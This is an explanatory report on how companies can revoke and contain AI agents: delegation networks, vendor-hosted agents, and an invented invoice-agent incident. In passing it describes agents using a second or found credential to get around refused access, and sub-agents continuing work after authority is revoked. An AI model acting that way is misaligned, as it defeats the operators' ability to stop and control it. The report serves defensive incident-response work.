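The procedure ends in one of three verdicts. The authority is settled ("quiescent", in the paper) if the evidence is complete and consistent and shows nothing that can still act. It is not settled if there is evidence of something that can still act, such as an open job, even if other evidence is missing. The verdict is undetermined if nothing that can still act has been found but some evidence is missing or contradictory. Waiting alone doesn't change either of the last two verdicts to settled.

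The cut stops authority from spreading, but an agent or job that already has permission can keep using it until each service installs its fence. Disabling an agent in the team's directory is something like the cut, so an agent that already has permission in the accounting system could keep using it until that system installs its own fence.

Zhu and Wang tested a working version of the design on 17 cases:

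| Situation | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The controller only cancels the task | 2 | The scheduled action still takes effect |
| Cut but no fence | 1 | The action still takes effect; not settled |
| Cut and fence | 2 | The service refuses the same action; settled |
| Cut and fence, then a restart or a process with outdated records | 2 | The service refuses the action; settled |
| Work moved to a second valid authority | 1 | The work continues; settled for the first authority |
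| Two actions accepted before the fence | 1 | Both have receipts; settled |
| A job still open, or a message in transit | 2 | Not settled |
| An opaque service or a missing fence | 2 | Undetermined |
| Conflicting, incomplete or invented records | 4 | The system rejects the improper requests |

The first three rows are the most informative. In each, the worker had scheduled the action before anyone intervened, so the difference in outcome is due to the fence.

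All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. A separately written checking program agreed with every result and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered to mislead it. But the tests ran between programs on a local machine, used harmless records in place of real actions, and didn't contact outside services. They check whether the design works as intended, not how any commercial product behaves, and a company can't buy this procedure as a setting in its agent platform.

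A company also needs evidence that it can check. According to Zhu and Wang, Moon Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026) addresses this need by organising the evidence for retiring an agent into authority, execution, commitments and operational state, and verifying it against a declared standard. Stopping the agent is a separate job, because reviewing the evidence doesn't close an open queue.

### Opaque services and vendor-hosted agents

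Outsiders can't see what some services are still doing. Zhu and Wang show that a service can't help prove that work has stopped if it has no reliable status query, no barrier, no enforced expiry and no final receipt.

The proof works like the earlier one about acknowledged revocations. The customer sees the same thing whether the vendor's platform has nothing left to do or holds one delayed call that can still make a payment, so the verdict should be "undetermined".

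Customers whose agents run in a vendor's cloud are usually in this position. A settings page that shows the agent as "off" may mean only that it won't accept new tasks. A week without incidents is also weak evidence that the agent has stopped, because a remaining job might not run until the end of the month.

The customer can often tell whether the agent's leftover work can still affect its own systems. If all the agent's payments go through the manufacturer's accounting system, the administrator can look there for scheduled payments, open approvals and recurring jobs that came from the agent. Once none remain and the system refuses new requests from the agent, any work left at the vendor can't make payments by that route. This depends on the accounting system recording where each job came from. If it runs all scheduled jobs under one service account, the administrator may have to check them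 by hand.

The vendor may also be able to act without using the customer's systems. Its platform could send mail from its own servers, connect to a supplier's system with a stored key, or pass the customer's files to another company. The customer can't block these actions with its own controls, so it needs evidence about them from the vendor.

Any one of the four things missing from an opaque service would reduce the customer's uncertainty if it covered everything that could still act. An enforced expiry may be the easiest to get. If the vendor discards every queued job after 24 hours, and jobs can't renew themselves or create new ones, the customer knows how long to wait. A promise that jobs "normally" finish within 24 hours doesn't set a limit, because some could run longer.

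A vendor's reply that an agent has "stopped" needs the same caution as any other acknowledgement. *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), a draft from the IETF, which publishes the OAuth standards, distinguishes between the receipt of an instruction, the outcome of enforcing it, and the observed effect.

### Sub-agents and agents with several masters

An agent often divides its task among other agents. Surapani and colleagues note that these sub-agents may have their own memory and credentials. Disabling the first agent's identity therefore doesn't necessarily affect them. Zhou and Zhang add in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) that a sub-agent can continue after the first agent has changed its plan.

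The usual tools for stopping agents are limited. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing groups of agents, compares several. Under A2A, a protocol agents use to communicate, an operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one by one, and according to the protocol, "success is not guaranteed" for each cancellation. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel framework, an operator can cancel a group's work, but agents that have already received their messages continue.

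A cautious team might decide to revoke everything downstream of the misbehaving agent. This can stop work that somebody else has properly authorised. Suppose the invoice agent and the payroll agent both use a document reader, and the document reader uses a translation agent at another company:

- company → invoice agent → document reader
- company → payroll agent → document reader
- document reader → translation agent

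If the team withdraws only the invoice agent's right to use the document reader, the payroll agent keeps its permission. Revoking everything downstream would shut down the reader and the translator, which would stop payroll unnecessarily.

A team can also revoke too little. If the payroll agent had never used the reader, both the reader and the translator should lose their authority. A team that can revoke only within its own company would disable the reader but leave the translator with its authority.

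Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule that avoids both errors. They treat the delegations as a network in which an agent has authority if at least one unbroken chain leads to it from a trusted starting point. Let *G* be the network, *e* the delegation to withdraw, and reach(*G*) the set of agents that have authority. The agents that should lose it are

*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) ∖ reach(*G* without *e*)

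The system lists who has authority before the change, works out who would still have it afterwards, and revokes it from the rest. In the first example, nobody loses authority, so the reader and the translator keep working for payroll. In the second, both lose it, even though the translator belongs to another company.

Several revocations made at once need to be evaluated together. If only one of the invoice and payroll agents' delegations is withdrawn, the reader keeps its authority through the other chain, but if both are withdrawn, it has none. A system that evaluates each change separately against the original network would wrongly report that no agent loses authority. In tests on random networks, combining separate results in this way missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases on average. A team that withdraws many permissions during an incident could easily make this error.

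VERA also requires the companies involved to sign records of who delegated to whom, so that a service can check the result without asking a central authority. Liu, Yu and Jiang tested it on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, running each 20 times. In 13 of the 25, an agent had more than one source of authority. In 320 selected cases where one source was withdrawn and another remained, VERA always preserved the shared agent, while revoking everything downstream always disabled it. Revoking only within one company missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed a company boundary.

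The repeated runs were nearly identical, so the evidence rests on 25 set-ups that the researchers designed. They also examined published applications and found shared agents in 8 of the 18 whose structure suited the analysis, which suggests that the problem isn't artificial.

VERA assumes that any one source of authority is enough for an agent to keep acting. A payment agent that needs approval from both finance and legal should stop when either withdraws, so it needs a different rule. VERA also determines who should lose authority but doesn't communicate that decision. If an attacker controls the document reader itself, the team should disable the reader for everyone rather than preserve its payroll permission.

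A shared agent that should stay active may still hold unfinished work from the agent that lost its authority. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and Lee, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before the organisation revokes its manager's grant. The export should not run if it depended entirely on that grant, but it may run if an independent grant also covers it. The system can tell these cases apart only if it recorded the separate grants, because a list of who currently has access would look the same in both.

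Zhu and Wang add a condition that prevents a shared agent from just relabelling old work as belonging to a second authority. The system must check that the second authority is still valid and sufficient for the job, then switch the job to it in a single step without widening the job's permissions. So the document reader could finish a payroll file under payroll's authority, but it couldn't use that authority to finish reading the invoice agent's files unless payroll was entitled to them.

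### A second credential

All these methods deal only with authority that the team knows about. Santos-Grueiro's guarantees explicitly assume that the agent has no other credential or channel. If an agent has four ways into the accounting system and the team revokes three, the fourth may still give it all the access it needs.

An agent may have a second credential from the start, such as an API key that its developer added in case the normal sign-in failed. The runtime might switch to this key the first time access is refused, without any decision by the model. An agent with permission to create keys or accounts could also have created another credential during its normal work.

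Agents can also find credentials in the material they read. Employees put passwords in messages, documents and support cases, which is why some Drift customers had to replace secrets unrelated to Drift. An agent trying to get around an error may use a key it finds in a shared document, even without hostile intent, if it has been told to finish the job and no effective rule stops it. If an attacker is directing the agent, the team should assume the attacker has copied every secret the agent could read.

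A retired agent can also regain access through old permissions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends removing the agent's identifier from every access list. Otherwise, a folder or database may still list the agent as an authorised user, and the permission could take effect again if somebody restores the identity.

The company is most likely to notice a second credential in the logs of the services that receive the agent's requests. After the revocation, the agent's usual requests might reappear there under another account or key, perhaps with the same supplier names or timing. Audit logs from the identity provider and from services that issue their own keys can show what the agent created before it lost access. Neither search is complete, since the company's records won't show a key that the agent found and used at an unrelated service.

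Preventing an agent from obtaining extra credentials is more reliable than revoking them afterward. An agent that processes invoices, for example, rarely needs permission to create credentials, and it doesn't need to read the folder where administrators keep their keys. A tool gateway that prevents the agent from accessing credentials also helps, but only for the credentials it manages.

### Harm that can and can't be reversed

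Revoking access doesn't undo what an agent has already done. Khan places the boundary at the point where a tool can no longer take back an action by itself, for example when it has handed an email over for delivery. Whether somebody else can then reverse the action depends on the type of action.

| Effect | What may still be possible | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or deleted record | Restore it from the version history or a backup | Decisions that people made from the wrong record |
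| Payment | Cancel it before it settles, or ask for a refund | Fees, or money that the recipient won't return |
| Order or contract | Cancel within the agreed terms | Charges, or a binding obligation |
| Message to someone outside the company | Send a correction | The recipient has read it |
| Exposed password or key | Replace it | Whatever someone did with it beforehand |
| Copied personal data or trade secrets | Ask for deletion, or take legal action | Copies that nobody can find |

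Copied data is usually the worst case because the company may never learn whether it has recovered every copy. Zhou and Zhang note that a stored result can survive after the agent loses access to the source. An agent that read a customer list on Monday and lost its database access on Tuesday can still use its notes from Monday.

Reversing an action is a separate action that needs its own authorisation. The agent may have been the only program set up to cancel its reservations, and it has now lost the access to do so. In Zhu and Wang's procedure, an action that a service accepted before its fence remains recorded as completed, and any compensation is a separate, authorised process. Somebody at the manufacturer therefore needs permission to cancel orders and request refunds without going through the agent.

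That person also has to find out what happened. An agent may lose its connection after sending a payment but before receiving the confirmation, so its history shows a failure even though the bank shows a completed payment. Zhou and Zhang warn that retrying an operation whose outcome is unknown can repeat it. Trying to reverse the operation without checking whether it went through can also cause problems, for instance if the supplier refunds a payment that never arrived.

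Delaying the final step can make some irreversible actions reversible. Suppose an agent sends 10 messages a minute to people outside the company, and the team needs 30 minutes to detect the problem and respond. Without a delay, all 300 messages have gone. If the mail system holds each message for 10 minutes, the last 100 are still waiting when the team acts, and an administrator can delete them. A hold of a little over half an hour would catch all 300, but it would delay every legitimate message by the same amount. Someone also has to delete the waiting messages, because a mail system that only stops accepting new messages from the agent will still send those on schedule.

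## Carrying out containment during an incident

In the first hour of an incident, the team has many jobs, including deleting messages that are still waiting to go out. The order matters because the agent can undo some steps if they are taken too early, and other steps destroy information the team will need later.

### An order of action

This order suits most incidents in which an agent is doing harm but no attacker seems to control it:

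1. Save logs and identifiers. The team copies the agent's settings, run history and list of connectors, and notes every account, application ID and key ID it used. Removing a connector later may erase these details. Five minutes is usually enough, since the receiving services keep their own logs.
2. Block new tokens by disabling the agent's identity, or the application through which it gets its tokens. Until then, the agent can replace whatever the team revokes.
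3. Remove refresh tokens and grants. A block may only suspend them, so they could work again when somebody lifts it.
4. End live sessions, including browser sessions. An agent that can't renew its access won't be able to start new ones.
5. Rotate keys. This often takes longest, because each key needs a visit to the service that issued it and other programs may depend on it.
6. Ask the vendor to halt the agent, which may also stop work that no longer needs the credentials. Someone should phone the vendor at the start, but the team shouldn't wait for an answer before taking the other steps.
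7. Test that each service refuses access.

### An invoice agent on its maker's connections

In this invented case, a billing clerk at the manufacturer has built a no-code agent that bills 1,000 customers on the first working day of each month. For each customer, the agent creates an invoice in the accounting system, emails it from the clerk's mailbox, and files a copy in an online portal where customers approve invoices for payment. The agent uses the clerk's own connections to all three: an API key the clerk created for the accounting system, a grant in Microsoft Entra for the mailbox, and OAuth tokens issued by the portal, which another company runs.

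At 9:00 one morning, the agent starts overcharging customers because it is reading the wrong column of a price list. It sends four invoices a minute. A customer phones at 9:30, after 120 have gone out, and the billing department takes ten minutes to reach the security team.

The team decides to act at the three services rather than disable the clerk's account. Customers are now sending their complaints to the clerk's mailbox, and the API key would probably keep working even if the account were disabled.

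The company's administrator can switch the agent off, but on this platform that only prevents new runs, and the current run will continue for hours. One person therefore phones the platform's operator while the others save the records, which takes until 9:45.

They deal with the portal and the mailbox first, because a wrong invoice does most of its harm once a customer has it. Removing the platform from the portal's list of connected applications takes effect immediately. For mail, the administrator removes only the clerk's grant and then revokes the clerk's sessions, because blocking the platform's application in Entra would also affect sixty colleagues who use it for their own flows. The clerk agrees not to reconnect the mailbox. It turns out that Exchange can reject the agent's access token before it expires, and the last email goes out at 9:50.

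The accounting key is harder to deal with because the warehouse's shipping program uses it too. Deleting the key immediately would stop the warehouse from printing labels for the 20 minutes it takes to give the program a new one. Replacing the key first would let the agent create more wrong invoices in the meantime, but customers wouldn't receive them. The team replaces the key first and deletes the old one at 10:05. By then the agent has created 260 invoices, of which 200 have reached customers by email and 180 through the portal. The operator confirms at 10:20 that the run has ended.

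| Service | What the team disabled | Who was affected | Evidence of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portal | The platform's connection to the clerk's account | Nobody else | The agent's requests fail from 9:45 |
| Mail | The clerk's grant and sessions | The clerk, who had to sign in again and lost the mail connection for two other flows | The agent's requests fail from 9:50, and no new invoices appear in the sent folder |
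| Accounting system | The old API key | The warehouse, for the minute the shipping program took to restart | The agent's requests fail from 10:05, while the shipping program works with its new key |

The operator's delay happened to help the team check that the services were refusing the credentials. The agent was still trying to send invoices, so each service's log showed refused requests. If the operator had ended the run at 9:41, the requests would have stopped whether or not the services still accepted the credentials, and the team would have had to test the credentials itself. It could have made a harmless request with the old API key, if it had a copy. It couldn't have done this with a token stored in the operator's cloud, but many platforms have a button for testing a connection, which should produce an error if the token has been revoked.

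The team also needs to know that legitimate work can continue. The FBI's *Countershift 01*, a guide to defending against automated attacks, suggests choosing an everyday task, such as a customer paying a bill, and repeating it after testing each protection. Here the clerk could send an ordinary email and the warehouse could print a label.

The team should keep watching the three logs because it can't tell whether the operator still has work queued. It should also cancel any payment reminders the accounting system has scheduled for the 260 invoices.

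### When to change the order

If the agent's mail token had been an ordinary one, it could have kept working until 11:15. In that case, the team should have deleted the accounting key at 9:45 so that the agent couldn't create invoices to email, even though deleting it would have stopped the warehouse for 20 minutes.

If money or confidential data is leaving the company, the team should cut off access before saving the records, or have a second person save them at the same time. Revoking a token doesn't normally erase a service's logs. The team can delete the agent later.

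The plan changes more when an attacker is involved. Someone who has copied the agent's tokens may notice when the first service rejects them, and use the tokens that still work to create new credentials. The team should therefore prepare all the changes in advance and make them at the same time. Disabling the clerk's whole account becomes reasonable, and halting the agent becomes less urgent because the attacker can use the tokens without it.

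If the company has tested the platform's off switch and knows it ends current runs, the team should press it first. In the invoice case, this would have protected all three services at once without interrupting the warehouse.

### Manual and automatic triggers

People made every decision in the invoice case, as they do with Okta's manual kill switch. A program could have acted much sooner. A rule might suspend the agent after ten invoices in a row that differ by more than 20% from what the customer usually pays. At four invoices a minute, it would have suspended the agent after two and a half minutes. The rule has to run in a system with access to the invoice amounts, such as the accounting system, because an identity provider handles sign-ins, not prices.

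The FBI recommends deciding in advance which containment actions, such as revoking compromised credentials, can run automatically and under what conditions. It cites one security firm's finding that in 2025 criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first system they reached. Another firm found that data theft began within 72 minutes in the fastest quarter of the intrusions it investigated. These figures describe attackers, but the case for deciding in advance also applies to an agent that makes mistakes quickly.

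Automatic triggers also stop agents that are working properly. ASD's ACSC's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), from Australia's national cyber security centre, advises that automated responses should be "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible". A rough calculation shows why the scope matters so much. Suppose that correcting a wrong invoice costs $20. The team took 15 minutes to act after the customer's call, during which the agent sent 60 invoices, so acting automatically at 9:30 would have saved $1,200. If a false alarm delays the billing by an hour and costs $100, the automatic trigger pays for itself as long as more than 1 alarm in 13 is genuine:

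100 / (1,200 + 100) ≈ 0.08

If the trigger instead disables the clerk's whole account, and a false alarm on billing day costs $3,000, about 71% of alarms would have to be genuine for the trigger to be worth using. An attacker who learns the rule could also set it off to stop the company's billing.

A sensible compromise is to let a program suspend the agent, and leave any action that affects people or other programs to someone on call. That person needs the authority to act alone. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), tells organisations to designate people who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions".

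### Narrower steps than a full cut-off

Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that failing to grasp the scope of an AI incident could lead to "excessive system-wide suspension".

Some products offer several levels of response. SC Media's *Orchid Security adds AI agent controls to identity platform* (2026) describes a product that can adjust an agent's permissions, revoke its credentials or suspend its workflow, and that has a kill switch for more serious cases.

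Restricting the agent to read-only access is often a good first step after an honest mistake. If the accounting system had let the administrator make the API key read-only, the agent could still have looked up orders but not created invoices. The shipping program would also have kept working if it only reads addresses. But making a person's key or grant read-only may also restrict that person. The change can also take effect slowly, because self-contained tokens keep their old permissions until they expire.

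Read-only access is the wrong choice for an agent that may be following an attacker's instructions, because the agent can steal data with read access alone.

The company could also require a person to approve each invoice. This works for ten invoices but probably not for 1,000. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people who get too many requests learn to click "allow" without thinking.

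### Restoring access without reviving the old grant

By 10:20, the manufacturer has 260 invoices to cancel and 1,000 customers to bill correctly. The clerk will want the agent back the same day. Pressing "reconnect" on each connector would be the quickest way to restore it, but would recreate the same broad access under the clerk's name. If the team had only suspended the old credentials, lifting the suspension could also make any stolen copies work again.

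It is safer to treat the agent as a new one:

1. The clerk corrects the price column, and the team deletes the interrupted run so that the platform can't resume it and repeat the old invoices.
2. The administrator creates an identity for the agent, with its own mailbox and its own account at the accounting system and the portal. Each account can do only what billing requires.
3. The clerk connects the agent to these accounts. The old grants and key stay deleted.
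4. The team checks that the old credentials still fail.
5. The agent sends a few invoices to an internal address, then ten to real customers after a person has approved each one, and then the rest.

If the platform can't use separate accounts, the clerk may have to reconnect using their own account. The company can still require a new grant with fewer permissions and set a date for replacing it.

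The team can re-enable a suspended identity after a false alarm. This is a reason to suspend an agent before removing its grants, if the team has time to check the alarm before removing them.

### How many companies can cut off an agent in one step

*AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a November 2026 survey of 214 leaders, which the survey platform Gather ran for NewCore, a company that sells identity software. Two in three could not cut off an AI agent in a single step. At most of the companies, agents can sign in with the credentials of the person they work for, as the invoice agent did. Most companies also use three or more sign-in methods, so the same agent may appear under a different name in each system.

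Companies that had a named owner for every agent were almost three times as likely to have a one-step cut-off, but the survey can't show that naming owners was the cause. A capable security team might well set up both, and a company that buys software for switching off agents may have to enter an owner for each one during set-up.

The answers are also the leaders' own estimates, which may be too optimistic. A company can't cut off an agent it doesn't know about. Most of the leaders who felt surest of their control said they could list every agent at their company, yet six in ten of these had found an agent in the past year that the security team hadn't approved or didn't know about.

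### Are identity systems fast enough?

Security specialists disagree about whether to rely on revoking identities or to check each action before it happens.

NewCore's chief executive told Zorz that the identity provider is the natural place for an off switch because it already issues and revokes the agent's credentials. NewCore has an obvious interest in this view, but the case for it is strong. Revocation works on agents whose runtime the customer can't change, and it also stops a thief who uses a stolen token outside the agent. It can also be fast. Microsoft warns of delays of up to 15 minutes at its services that react to revocations, but in ERNW's tests SharePoint and Teams usually cut off access within 40 seconds. At services that don't react to revocations, short-lived tokens limit the delay. Checking each action instead requires a checkpoint that every action passes through, which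 a vendor-hosted agent often doesn't have.

One reason to check each action is that revocation can only follow detection. If the invoice agent had sent four invoices a second instead of four a minute, all 1,000 would have gone out in just over four minutes, long before the first customer phoned. Even an instant revocation at 9:30 would not have stopped any of them. Livingston (2026), in *The AI agent kill switch problem*, calls the gap between fast attacks and identity controls a liability for companies, and reports that 41% of organisations say an AI agent has led to a security incident. That figure doesn't show how many of the incidents a faster system would have prevented.

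A reader's comment on NIST's blog post objects, more fundamentally, that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. Stored permission decisions are a further problem. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by Australia's ASD's ACSC with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, gives the scenario of a customer-support agent that receives broad access when it starts. After an attacker compromises one of its components, the agent keeps relying on stored decisions and so can use sensitive account functions that should require a fresh check each time. The guidance recommends a central policy check on every request.

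But a check catches only the errors its rule tests for. A check on whether the clerk's agent was allowed to send invoices would have passed all 1,000 times. To catch the mistake, the check would have had to compare the prices with some reference.

For an agent in a vendor's cloud, the customer can usually make such checks only at the receiving services, if those services offer them. If an accounting system can limit amounts or require approval for unusual ones, the customer should use those controls for actions that are hard to reverse, even if it can revoke tokens quickly. Revocation is still necessary for stolen credentials and for anything these controls don't cover.

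### Official guidance

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents with AI agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies use "super intelligence", or SI, for what their earlier publications called AI. The document recommends that organisations build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent rapidly, run drills, and verify containment before an agent resumes work.

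The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they "may also apply" to those that deploy them. A customer that doesn't control the runtime can't build a way to terminate the agent, so it depends on the vendor for that. The definition of an incident is also narrow, covering significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or controls. It doesn't primarily cover an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions, and it probably doesn't cover the invoice agent, which was doing its assigned job badly. The company would have to contain both, so its own response plan needs a wider definition.

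*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticises the practices for leaving victims exposed. The practices do include coordinating with affected parties and creating a channel for outsiders to report incidents. The manufacturer could also benefit from such a channel, since it learned of its problem from a customer.

NIST has not finished its guidance on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on the subject in February. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NCCoE offers a summary of the comments and still invites more on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

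For now, NIST's thinking is clearest in its blog post, which opposes sharing credentials with agents and giving them long-lived keys. The post says that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to whoever operates them. NIST's draft *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025) acknowledges that self-contained tokens are hard to revoke, which makes systems built on them somewhat less secure. It also assigns incident response to both the cloud provider and the customer. Customers can cite this to a vendor that considers incident response the customer's problem.

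The guidance from the Australian centre and its allies is stricter and more detailed. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which arguably rules out letting them send invoices unsupervised.

### Preparing for the next incident

Most of the delay in the invoice case came from decisions the manufacturer had made months earlier. The team had to work around the clerk's mailbox because the agent had no identity of its own, and around the warehouse because two programs shared a key. The allied guidance recommends giving each agent a distinct identity with its own keys, keeping a register of approved agents, and refusing access to unlisted agents. The register has limits because many accounts exist only inside individual applications. Orchid Security, which sells tools for finding such accounts, estimates that two-thirds of nonhuman accounts do.

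Each agent also needs an owner who knows what depends on it and can approve a shutdown. NewCore's chief executive suggests the rule "no owner, no credential" and recommends recording the owner in the identity provider, because a spreadsheet goes out of date when somebody leaves. A deputy is also useful for nights and holidays.

The allied guidance also recommends replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. The invoice agent works about four hours a month, so its key does not need to be valid the rest of the time.

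Drills show whether these arrangements work. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, describes a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system that fails. The exercise lets people practise decisions but doesn't measure how long a service keeps accepting a token. To measure this, the company can build a test agent that makes a harmless request to each service every ten seconds, then ask whoever is on call to cut it off. Someone else should record when that person finds the right credentials, gets approval and makes each change, and when each service accepts its last request. The company can then use these measured times in the exposure-window formula. It's worth running one drill at night, when the person who normally knows the answers is asleep.

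With a separate identity, ten-minute tokens at all three services and the automatic rule about unusual amounts, the same pricing mistake would have triggered a suspension at 9:02:30. Even if every service had accepted the agent's tokens for another ten minutes, 50 customers would have received a wrong invoice instead of 200, and the suspension wouldn't have disrupted the warehouse.
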